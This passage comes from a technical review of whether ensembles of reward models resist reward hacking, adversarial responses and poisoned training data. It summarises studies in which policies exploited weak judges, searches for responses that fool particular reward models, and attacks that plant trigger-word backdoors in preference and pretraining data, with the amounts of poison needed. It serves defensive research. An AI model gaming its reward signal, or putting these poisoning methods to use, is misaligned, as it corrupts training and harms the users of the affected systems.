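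The result is a reason for caution about relying on different model families for diversity, but it doesn't show that trained reward models from four families would fail in the same way. The evaluators were small prompted models, mostly base models without instruction tuning. Such models may share a tendency to continue a confident solution with "Yes", and preference training might reduce it.

Supplying a few correct answers helped more than adding evaluators. In a separate run with a single evaluator, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 10 per cent of the evaluation prompts, and accuracy remained stable. With correct answers in only 1 per cent of prompts, accuracy declined slightly. This fits the theoretical result that the members' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. Correct answers are available in mathematics, but a developer who wants to reward good advice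 or good prose would need some other trusted check.

Evaluators can also share an error because they all follow the same instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions to satisfy rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for a good answer. One language model checked the responses against the criteria during training. Afterwards, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same responses.

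With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy increasingly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. On medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39 per cent of the policy's newly gained credits early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The weaker judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Both are OpenAI models, and similar proportions don't prove that they failed on the same responses. Still, a developer who combined them could not count on one to catch the other's mistakes.

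A second problem remained even with better judges. Strong judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics had mostly rewarded completeness. A panel of judges from several companies would not correct this if every judge still had to follow the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel only for evaluation, so how well it would have worked as a training reward is unknown.

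### An audit of five released reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models that other developers had trained and released. Three were versions of DeBERTa, an older Microsoft architecture, and the others were built on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 GSM8K problems. The researchers used 200 of these problems to tune and check their methods and the other 120 for the final test. They ran best-of-n selection on the same solutions with each of the 31 possible subsets of the five reward models.

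If a researcher adds a strong reward model to a weak one and the results improve, the cause may be the new member's quality rather than the larger ensemble. Afrin and Shihab avoided this problem by using subsets. They compared the full ensemble with the average result of its five members, each used alone.

The full ensemble's rate of selecting a correct answer was 0.028 higher, or about three more problems in the test. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.003 to 0.058, so the true gain could be close to zero. The ensemble's overstatement of the selected answer's quality fell by much more, 0.107 (95 per cent interval 0.080 to 0.139). Averaging can reduce overstatement without changing which answer is selected, because it makes extreme scores less extreme. A developer who monitored only the gap between scores and quality would overestimate how much the ensemble had improved the answers.

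The policy was weak, with only about 3 per cent of its solutions correct, and 76 of the 120 test problems had no correct solution among the 32. On the other 44, the aggregation rules did about equally well:

| Aggregation rule | Correct selections |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model, chosen in advance | 9 |
| CARE, which models shared influences on the scores | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
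| Mean with a disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on measured error covariances | 13 |

No rule was reliably better than the plain mean. A difference of one problem is far too small to tell the rules apart, so a larger test might still show that another rule is better. Every rule also missed most of the available correct answers.

In an earlier run, Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of four ensemble members, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, against a separate reward model built on Llama. The effective number of members was only about 1.5, which corresponds to an average error correlation of between 0.5 and 0.6. The Llama model's own mistakes can inflate this correlation, but the result still offers little support for treating the three model families as independent.

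Neither run shows whether mixing model families is better than staying within one. In the earlier run, both two-member ensembles combined DeBERTa models. The later audit included seven mixed-family pairs and three same-family pairs, but the published results average over all ensembles of each size. Reporting the two kinds of pair separately would help, though the mixed pairs would also differ in size, training data and individual accuracy.

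### The missing test of pretraining source

To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would have to build reward models on different pretrained models, train them on the same preferences, and then optimize policies against matched ensembles. There appears to be no such experiment from 2025 or 2026, although one may exist.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about freedom, success and ability, while the Gemma-based models favored words about love, family and friendship. The original language models had the same tendencies before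 reward model training.

To rule out differences in later training as the cause, Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from both model families, with identical settings and preference data. The difference persisted when they varied the source and amount of data. Combining the two families would therefore give a developer some diversity that training on the same preference data doesn't easily erase.

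It is less clear how much this diversity would protect an ensemble. Of the ten answers that the Gemma-based models scored highest, on average five concerned relationships and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 for relationships and 2.3 for individual achievement or freedom. Both groups gave high scores to words about relationships, so a policy could still find answers that score well with both. One-word answers are also weak evidence of whether the models share a tendency to overrate padding or false confidence in longer responses.

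Adding a model from another family can improve accuracy on fixed tests. *BaseReward* (2025) describes an ensemble of reward models built on Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL 3, which process both images and text. Adding a text-only reward model built on Qwen 3 raised average accuracy on text tests from 80.7 to 82.7 per cent. But the added model had trained only on text, so it may have helped because it specialized in text. Accuracy on fixed pairs also doesn't predict behavior under optimization very well, as the nearly identical test scores of the 25 T5 reward models showed.

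Researchers could test this more directly by training Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to similar accuracy on the same preferences. They could then compare ensembles of four Llama-based models, four Gemma-based models, and two of each, using the same policy and the same amount of optimization. This would still mix the effects of architecture and pretraining text, because the two families differ in both. Separating them would require pretraining one architecture on several corpora. Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained T5 models, so researchers already have the single-corpus models for that comparison.

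## Experiments with adversarial inputs

An attacker may have access to only one member of an ensemble, for instance because the developer included a reward model that anyone can download. The attacker can prepare a response that fools this model and hope that it fools the others too. The transfer rate, the share of such responses that also fool another member, measures how well diversity protects against this attacker. If the rate is low, the minimum or median of the members' scores will usually expose the response.

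A moderately low transfer rate is not enough to protect an ensemble if the attacker can keep trying. If each prepared response independently has a 20 per cent chance of fooling a second member, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten will.

### Earlier results from image classifiers

Researchers first studied transfer in image classifiers, which can misidentify a picture after changes too small for people to notice. The 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples* treats transfer as easier between models with the same architecture than between models with different ones. But *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found no consistent difference among five classifiers, three of which shared a design called ResNet. The researchers altered 100 images that all five models had classified correctly. Of the images altered to fool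 one model, 61 to 95 per cent also fooled a second model. Images altered to fool VGG-16, which has a different architecture, fooled the smallest ResNet slightly more often than images altered to fool the other two ResNets did.

Making a second model give one particular wrong label was much harder, and worked at most 4 per cent of the time. When the researchers prepared images against four models at once, however, a fifth model gave the chosen label for 11 to 46 per cent of them. Attacking a reward model is probably harder than causing any wrong label but easier than causing a particular one. The attacker needs the score to be too high, but a score can be wrong in only two directions, whereas these classifiers chose among 1,000 labels.

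Liu and colleagues also compared the directions in which a small change to an image would most affect each model. These directions were almost at right angles to each other, which made the models seem very diverse, but the models' boundaries around the correct label lay in much the same places, so the same altered images could cross several of them.

Low transfer did not protect a combined defence from an attacker who targeted all of it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three detectors of altered images and rejected an image if any detector flagged it, much as using an ensemble's minimum score rejects a response that any member scores low. Transfer between pairs of detectors ranged from 18 to 96 per cent. The researchers got past all three at once by altering images only 60 per cent more than was needed to fool a classifier with no detectors, and people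 still could not see the changes.

Training the members to be different did not solve the problem either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined three ensemble defences on a standard set of small images:

| How the members differed | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|
| Each learned a different task | under 5% |
| Training rewarded diverse predictions | 0% |
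| Each used a different numerical precision | 1.5% |

The first two had reported accuracies of 57 and 48 per cent under attack in their developers' tests, but much of this apparent robustness arose because the attacks had stopped too early or run into numerical problems.

*ATHENA* (2020) reports more encouraging results for large, varied sets of weak defences. It found that they could complement each other, though two or three were rarely enough against every kind of attack. Neither result carries over directly to reward models. Text is harder to search than images because it doesn't change in tiny continuous steps, but an attacker can write an entirely new response instead of making invisible changes to an existing one.

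### Searching for disagreement between reward models

The strongest evidence for using diverse reward models comes from Adv-RM, a method that Bukharin and colleagues developed to find and repair weaknesses in reward models. It trains a language model to write responses that a target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. When the two disagree this much, at least one must be badly wrong, and the second model's very low score suggests that the target is overrating a poor response.

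In the first experiment, the two reward models differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data. Even so, for each of 128 test prompts, the method found a response that the target scored above average and a larger gold model scored far below ordinary responses. An ordinary policy trained for too long against the target produced such a response for only about 1 per cent of prompts. Even a change of seed can therefore help against an attacker who knows one member of the ensemble.

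The researchers then attacked three leading reward models. Four people judged 50 pairs of responses for each method, and two language models judged a larger set. An attack succeeded when the judge preferred the response that the target had scored lower.

| Target reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Responses the target overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repetition of the prompt |
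| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Text without punctuation |

By human judgement, ordinary overoptimization succeeded only 18 to 24 per cent of the time against these models.

The 24 per cent figure may partly reflect a weakness that the Llama judge shares with the Llama-based target, since the researchers warn that adversarial responses may fool LLM judges too. But inconsistent verdicts also lowered the figure, because a judge had to prefer the same response in both orders of presentation.

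Each target reward model had a different conspicuous weakness, and attacks on one mostly failed to transfer to the others. Bukharin and colleagues report weak transfer for attacks on the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models, which both come from NVIDIA but use different pretrained models. A developer would hope to see such limited transfer before combining the models in an ensemble.

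### Why the low transfer is partly built in

The search was very unlikely to find attacks on Skywork or Nemotron 340B that transferred to Llama-Nemotron 70B, because it used Llama-Nemotron as the second reward model and favored responses that this model scored very low. This largely explains why the attacks on Nemotron 340B did not transfer to Llama-Nemotron.

Attacks in the opposite direction, on Llama-Nemotron, are better evidence. The second model in that search was an in-house reward model, and the attacks did not transfer to Nemotron 340B even though nothing in the search explicitly prevented it. However, the in-house model may resemble Nemotron 340B.

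Searching for responses on which two models disagree could also reduce transfer to models not used in the search. Suppose half of the target model's weaknesses are unique to it and the other half are shared by every reward model. The search finds only the unique weaknesses, because the second model scores responses that exploit the shared ones just as highly as the target does. The resulting attacks then transfer to no other model, even though attacks on the shared weaknesses would work on all of them.

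Bukharin and colleagues show that leading reward models have many individual weaknesses. They acknowledge that their method may miss responses that every reward model wrongly scores highly, so their results do not show how many weaknesses the models share.

### Which weaknesses several model families share

Researchers can look for shared weaknesses by giving many reward models the same flawed responses, chosen without regard to whether the models disagree. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) does this with RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and one that has a specific kind of flaw. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, lawyers wrote or revised the good responses, and a language model introduced the flaws while keeping the length and structure nearly the same. The other pairs come from an existing general-purpose test.

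Eight open reward models, with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters, preferred the better response in 68 to 84 per cent of the test pairs. The averages hide large differences between kinds of flaw:

| Flaw in the worse response | Lowest model | Highest model | Models below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented legal sources | 34% | 98% | 2 of 8 |
| Reasoning bent towards the user's wishes | 51% | 99% | 1 of 8 |
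| Good answer to a similar but different prompt | 45% | 90% | 5 of 8 |
| Missing part of a legal test | 46% | 79% | 7 of 8 |
| Removal of justified caveats | 21% | 77% | 4 of 8 |

Invented sources often fooled a small Qwen-based model and one of the Llama-based models, but the other six chose the better response at least 84 per cent of the time. Reasoning that followed the user's wishes was a serious problem only for the smaller InternLM2 model. An ensemble would probably help with weaknesses like these.

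No model scored above 79 per cent on missing legal elements or missing caveats, whereas at least one model exceeded 80 per cent on each of the other eleven flaws. Seven models, including Qwen, InternLM2, Llama and Mistral models, scored below 70 per cent on missing elements. On a separate set of training pairs, both flaws were also among the three or four legal categories where each of the eight models scored lowest. In both cases, something important is missing from text that still reads well, which may make the flaw hard for any reward model to detect.

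A reward model's base model family did not predict its weaknesses well. FsfairX, which is built on Llama 3, differed from the Mistral-based RM-Mistral by an average of only 5 percentage points across the thirteen flaws, but from Skywork's Llama 3.1 model by 15 points. The groups that developed FsfairX and RM-Mistral overlapped, so similar training data could explain the resemblance, but so could the two models' similar overall accuracy. Sharing a developer did not guarantee similarity, since two models from Skywork's second series, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, differed by 16 points.

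The published results give each model's success rate but not which pairs it got wrong. Some failure rates are high enough that the failures must overlap. On the 70 test pairs with missing caveats, the Llama-based GRM model chose the worse response 55 times and FsfairX 42 times, so they must have failed on at least 27 of the same pairs. GRM and RM-Mistral, which come from different model families, must have failed together on at least 15.

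For missing legal elements, the failure rates are consistent with a much wider range of overlap. The best model failed on 15 of 70 pairs, so all eight could have failed together on anywhere from 0 to 15. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together on almost none. Results for individual pairs would show the actual number without running any new models.

RewardHackBench also did not search for responses that would fool these particular reward models, so its rates describe known kinds of flaw. A determined attacker might succeed much more often.

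### Attacks that transfer between LLM judges

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) measured transfer more directly, by testing whether text written to manipulate one LLM judge's verdict also worked on other judges. Attacks transferred between open-weight judges 50.5 to 62.6 per cent of the time, but between open-weight and leading commercial judges only 22.4 to 35.2 per cent. Committees of five to seven judges with mixed architectures reduced the attack success rate to between 10.2 and 26.8 per cent.

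Maloyan (2026) reports in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* that attacks succeeded 73.8 per cent of the time against Gemma-3-4B alone and 19.3 per cent of the time against a committee of seven. Maloyan attributes the drop to the committee's diversity. But Gemma-3-4B was the most vulnerable judge, so replacing it with almost any other would also have helped.

Some attacks transfer between models much better than others. *JevAdvBench* (2026) tested eight open models on inputs that had fooled another model built for making decisions, without searching for new attacks. The inputs reversed 34 to 52 per cent of the models' correct decisions. Changes to wording and structure worked less than 13 per cent of the time on every model. Misleading context, including flawed reasoning, was usually the most effective, and it worked better on five of the models than on the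 original target. Most of these models were not reward models, but the pattern suggests that diversity may help more against odd sensitivities to wording than against persuasive but flawed arguments.

Alazraki, Tan and colleagues found in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that responses tuned to score well with one LLM judge also scored higher with judges from other developers, although people rated them no better. Judges can also share obvious weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that leading judges from several companies sometimes accepted answers with almost no content. Reward models trained specifically to reject such answers almost never accepted them, so this weakness was avoidable.

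### Three attackers with different access

Most of this evidence concerns an attacker who knows only one member of the ensemble. Adv-RM provides evidence that diversity helps in this case, at least against weaknesses peculiar to one reward model, as do results from mixed committees of judges. Diversity protects less against flaws that many models fail to detect. The protection also depends on keeping the other members secret, which is difficult if the ensemble consists of well-known public models.

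An attacker who can query the ensemble does not need to know its members. They can try responses and keep those with high combined scores, or train an imitation of the whole ensemble and attack that. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains that the second approach depends on whether attacks on the imitation also work on the real system. They can work even if attacks rarely transfer between members, because the imitation learns from the members' combined output.

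The closest evidence for reward models comes from Coste and colleagues, whose ensembles of models trained with different random seeds withstood large best-of-n searches when they used cautious aggregation rules. However, an ordinary policy generated the responses, and a deliberate attacker could write much stranger ones.

The hardest case is an attacker who can optimize against all members. The image-classifier ensembles failed almost completely against such attacks. For reward models, the best evidence comes from policies trained against a combined score, which found habits that every member rewarded, even without a human attacker. Adv-RM does not test this case, because its attack responses must get a low score from a second reward model. No published experiment appears to have tested an attack on all members directly, by searching for responses that raise the minimum score across reward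 models from several families and then having people judge them.

### Plain ensembles and adversarially trained reward models

Developers can also use disagreement between reward models to repair a single model. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the responses that Adv-RM had found to the preference data, each paired with a better ordinary response, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of search and training, they no longer found successful attacks, though their search still could not detect errors that both reward models shared.

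Judged by a gold model, policies trained against the repaired model did as well as or better than policies trained against two plain ensembles, one that averaged the scores and one that also subtracted a penalty for disagreement. The policies trained against the repaired model had only a slightly higher best gold reward, and their main advantage was that quality declined less as training continued.

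With real preference data and LLM judges, the repaired model gave the most stable training of all the methods. The policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a single conventional reward model. The experiment did not include an ensemble that mixed model families, which might have done better.

The same experiments suggest why penalizing disagreement may achieve little. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the responses Adv-RM found (−0.70). Extreme disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but penalizing disagreement on every response mostly adds noise while the policy still produces ordinary responses.

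The repaired model also had the advantage of more computation. Conventional training took 224 GPU-hours, including 32 for the reward model, and two rounds of Adv-RM brought the total to 672. The extra 448 GPU-hours could have trained 14 more reward models of the same size, though scoring every response with all of them would have required still more computation.

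## Poisoned training data

An attacker who can corrupt the training data can teach the reward models an error during training instead of searching for a response that fools the finished ensemble. The poisoned models may still score ordinary responses as accurately as unpoisoned ones. If the same poison reaches every member, they all learn the same error, and no aggregation rule can correct it. How much an ensemble helps therefore depends on which data its members share.

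### Three routes into a reward model

Poisoned data can enter through the preference labels. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that RLHF at scale needs many human annotators, any of whom might add poisoned examples. If each reward model in the ensemble learns from a separate group of annotators, one malicious annotator can poison the training data of only one model.

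An attacker can also poison the responses that annotators compare by adding pairs of responses to a public dataset, as *Best-of-Venom* assumes. New annotators would not necessarily remove this poison. If a planted response praises some company and is also better written than the other response, an honest annotator may prefer it too. To avoid sharing the poison, the ensemble's members need different prompts and responses as well as different labels.

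Developers who choose their data separately may still choose the same poisoned dataset. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built poisoned fine-tuning data that also raised language models' benchmark scores. Every developer who cares about the benchmark would therefore have the same reason to use the data. The attacks still succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time after a language model had used the poisoned examples to generate new ones and a filter had removed close copies.

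A reward model also inherits what its base model learned from web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that comments on public websites can end up in pretraining data. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97 per cent of the documents in the Dolma 3 corpus and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. Two developers who pretrain separately can therefore collect the same planted page, though they may process it differently. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite the documents, the less natural kinds of poison disappeared, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

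The table shows which differences between members can keep one attack from reaching all of them.

| What differs between members | Poisoned labels | Poisoned responses | Poisoned web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random seed or architecture | no | no | no |
| Annotators, but not responses | yes | not reliably | no |
| The whole preference dataset | yes | yes | no |
| Pretraining text | no | no | yes, if the texts do not overlap |

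A reward model's architecture does not keep poisoned examples out of its training data, because the attacker changes only the data. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) applies such an attack to reward models with several architectures.

The choice of base model can still affect how well a poisoning attack works. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, corrupted 10 per cent of a preference dataset and trained three language models on it. In one setting, the same attack succeeded 49 per cent of the time on OLMo-1B, 31 per cent on Qwen1.5-4B and 13 per cent on Gemma2-2B. An ensemble built on different base models might therefore contain some less affected members, but its developer would not know in advance which ones.

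### How little poisoned preference data is enough

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who adds a secret trigger word to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as better. They trained Llama 2-based reward models of two sizes on the same dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. The table shows how often each model gave the safer response the higher score.

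| Poisoned share of data | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |

An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the poison, because poisoned models are about as accurate as clean ones when the trigger is absent. With 5 per cent poison, each of the two models was wrong on more than 71 per cent of the test pairs with the trigger, so both must have been wrong on at least 43 per cent of them. An ensemble of the two would therefore have offered little protection.

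*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested a released 7B reward model with the same backdoor. Adding the trigger reversed 92.5 per cent of the preferences the model had previously got right.

The backdoor was harder to pass on to a policy. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5 per cent of the data before a policy trained with the reward model gave harmful answers to prompts containing the trigger. But in best-of-n selection, the reward model chooses the response directly, so the lower figure of 0.5 per cent is more relevant.

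*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier studies in which poisoning 1 to 5 per cent of the preference data was enough to steer reward models or policies. *SAFER* (2025) cites a case in which 0.5 per cent was enough to plant a backdoor in a policy trained on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Best-of-Venom*, 1,000 to 2,000 planted preference pairs made reward models favor responses that mention a chosen subject in the way the attacker wants. The effect weakened when the researchers replaced the subject with a similar one, so the models had learned about the subject as well as the style of the planted text. Unlike random label noise, these errors do not average out.

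The percentage of poisoned data is a poor guide to the danger. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on the same clean data with the same number of poisoned examples. The attacks succeeded between 3 and 80 per cent of the time, depending only on which poisoned examples were used. Rando and Tramèr had found little benefit in poisoning the most harmful conversations instead of random ones. But they ranked conversations one at a time, whereas Muhamed and colleagues evaluated whole sets, in which examples can duplicate or reinforce each other. An ensemble that withstands randomly chosen poison might therefore fail against an attacker who chooses the examples more carefully.

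### Poison in pretraining text

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. This held even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

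If this also holds for reward models, adding a larger member trained on more data would not make an ensemble safer. But producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this for a more complex behavior. They pretrained models of three sizes on text that was 0.1 per cent poison, then trained them on clean data to operate a computer, including with examples to imitate, preference data and reinforcement learning. The models still tended to issue an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. With the more effective of two triggers, the 4-billion-parameter model did so at least once in 32 attempts on 93 per cent of prompts, the 1.7-billion model on 52 per cent and the 0.6-billion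 model on 13 per cent. On clean inputs, the poisoned models performed as well as unpoisoned ones.

In this setting, the attack never worked after the later training when 250 documents were used, at any of the three model sizes. With 50,000 documents and the less effective trigger, it worked on 0.6 per cent of prompts for the smallest model, 21 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and results varied widely between runs, but they do not suggest that a constant number of documents is enough. The finding that a near-constant number is enough therefore holds for a simple behavior measured straight after pretraining, and may not extend to one that must survive further training.

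The effect of model size is unclear too. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a planted preference for one company over another. After instruction tuning, their 65-million-parameter model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and their 709-million-parameter model less than 15 per cent. The two studies tested different behaviors and mostly different model sizes, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but a developer can't rely on either large or small ensemble members to resist poisoning.

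None of these three studies built reward models on the poisoned base models. A backdoor that makes a model write a certain command may have no effect in a reward model, which only outputs a score. A planted preference seems more likely to persist in a reward model, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of their base models' value biases.

### What one corrupted member can do

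If poisoned data corrupts only one member, the aggregation rule matters a great deal. Suppose an attacker controls one member of a five-member ensemble, and the four uncorrupted members score a poor answer 0 and a good answer 1. The corrupted member can promote the poor answer by scoring it 10, or demote the good one by scoring it −10.

| Response | Honest members | Corrupted member | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
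|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer, scored honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor answer, promoted | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Good answer, scored honestly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good answer, sunk | 1 | −10 | −1.2 | 1 | −10 | −5.6 |

Raising the poor answer's score puts it ahead only under the mean, as an honest mistake by one member would. Lowering the good answer's score puts the poor answer ahead under every rule except the median.

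Taking the minimum score gives each member a veto. In best-of-n selection, an attacker can make the corrupted member give −10 to every response except the one the attacker wants. That response wins even if every uncorrupted member scores it lowest. A backdoor that reverses a reward model's preferences whenever the prompt contains a trigger comes close to this attack. Limiting every member's scores to a fixed range would reduce one member's influence on the mean but would not remove the veto.

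If one member of a five-model ensemble is corrupted, the median still falls between the two middle honest scores. Three corrupted members can set it to any value. The attacker may need fewer than three if some honest members make the same mistake. Suppose two of the four honest members overrate a flattering answer, so the honest scores are 0, 0, 10 and 10. A single corrupted member can then raise the median to 10.

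### Giving each member separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) turned this idea into a defence with a mathematical guarantee. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of several parts, the developer trains one classifier on each part, and the classifiers vote. In an ensemble of reward models, each model could vote for whichever of two responses it scores higher.

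Because the parts do not overlap, one added example can reach only one member. Suppose response A has n_A votes and response B has n_B, and an attacker adds r poisoned examples. At most r members change. In the worst case, each of them switches from A to B, so A still wins as long as

n_A − r > n_B + r, or r < (n_A − n_B)/2

If 50 members vote 40 to 10 for A, A is guaranteed to win only if r, the number of poisoned examples, is less than 15. With 14, A still wins by at least 26 to 24. With 15, the attacker could force a tie, and with 16, B could win.

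Removing an example counts the same as adding one. Changing an example can count as two such changes, because the old version may leave one part and the new version enter another. The same vote therefore withstands only seven changed examples. But if the rule that assigns preference pairs to parts ignores their labels, a pair with a flipped label stays in the same part, and the vote withstands 14 flipped labels.

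The guarantee holds however the attacker designs the poison, even if the members' errors are not independent. Each example's part must depend only on the example itself, since otherwise adding one example could move many others to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same data always produce the same model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoor triggers if the trigger works only when the attacker has poisoned the training data. The guarantee shows only that this much poison cannot change the result, not that A is the better response.

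The price is that each member learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 50,000 training examples:

| Members | Images per member | Average member's accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned images withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | not reached |

The last column gives the number of training images an attacker can add or remove while half of the test images still provably get a correct result. With 1,000 members, fewer than half of the results are correct even without poison. More members allow a larger winning margin, but beyond some point the individual members become so inaccurate that the margin shrinks.

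Rando and Tramèr's 0.5 per cent attack flipped the labels of 212 pairs in their dataset. For the same method to guarantee that this cannot change a result, the winner needs a margin of at least 425 votes. Even if the vote were unanimous, the developer would need 425 reward models, each trained on about 100 pairs.

Ghitu and Wicker have built an ensemble of about that size for another task, choosing the right software tool for a request. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a small language model on 100 examples each. The vote was correct 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before this training, and the median result withstood 249 poisoned examples. Running all 500 copies one after another on a single GPU took 150 seconds per request, while running one took 0.3 seconds. A model may also learn much less from 100 examples about human preferences, on which annotators often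 disagree, than about which tool to use.

Better methods can reduce this drawback somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) assigns each example to several members by a fixed rule and obtains stronger guarantees. But there may not be much room for improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true and the members learn as efficiently as possible from their data, splitting the data is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

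### A shared pretrained model breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that a poisoned example reaches only one member. If all 50 members start from the same pretrained model, a single poisoned web page can influence all of them. In principle, it could change a vote from 40 to 10 to 0 to 50. Separate preference data would still protect against poisoned preferences, but the guarantee would not cover poisoned pretraining text.

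Developers may still want ensemble members to share a model because it can improve accuracy. In a second version of Levine and Feizi's method, all members use the same image features, learned without labels from the whole training set, and only the labels are divided among them. With 50 members, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 70 to 91 per cent. But the guarantee then covers only flipped labels, so the developer has to trust the images. Ghitu and Wicker likewise limit their guarantee for preference training to changes in the preference data.

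To extend the guarantee to pretraining, a developer would have to divide the web text into 50 parts and pretrain a separate model on each. Using a few base models from different organisations would be more practical. If five members had no training data in common and all agreed, an attacker would have to corrupt three of them to change a majority vote. But if the organisations all use Common Crawl, one planted page may reach all five, and the developer usually can't check.

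### The lack of direct tests

Few studies appear to test reward model ensembles directly against poisoned data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) gives guarantees for a single simple reward model, not an ensemble. *SAFER* mentions methods that filter preference data using heuristics or ensembles, but filtering data is different from combining the scores of several reward models.

Ghitu and Wicker also ran the closest experiment. They divided a preference dataset into 20 parts, trained a copy of the same language model on each, and had the copies vote on every token of a response. With 10 per cent of the data poisoned, the ensemble reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 combinations of model, target and sampling temperature. Where the single model was most vulnerable, the rate fell from 48.9 to 5.7 per cent.

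The mathematical guarantee cannot explain this result, because 20 members can withstand at most nine poisoned examples and here nearly every member must have received some. Each member's training data had about the same percentage of poisoned examples as the single model's, but only a twentieth as many. That may have been too few to learn the attack well, which would fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the percentage. The members may also have learned less of everything, including the honest preferences.

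These members were text-writing policies, not reward models. The argument for using reward model ensembles against poisoning therefore depends on how poison spreads through shared data and on results from classifiers and policies.

Results from classifiers warrant some caution. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers had tested over 73 per cent of the defences on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits. Hardly any had been tested against an attacker who knew about the defence, and those that Abad and colleagues retested under harder conditions often did much worse. A proof such as Levine and Feizi's holds even if the attacker knows the defence. But the accuracy lost by dividing up 50,000 small images is weak evidence of how much a reward model would lose by learning from a fraction of the preference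 data.

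## How much released models share, and how developers combine reward signals

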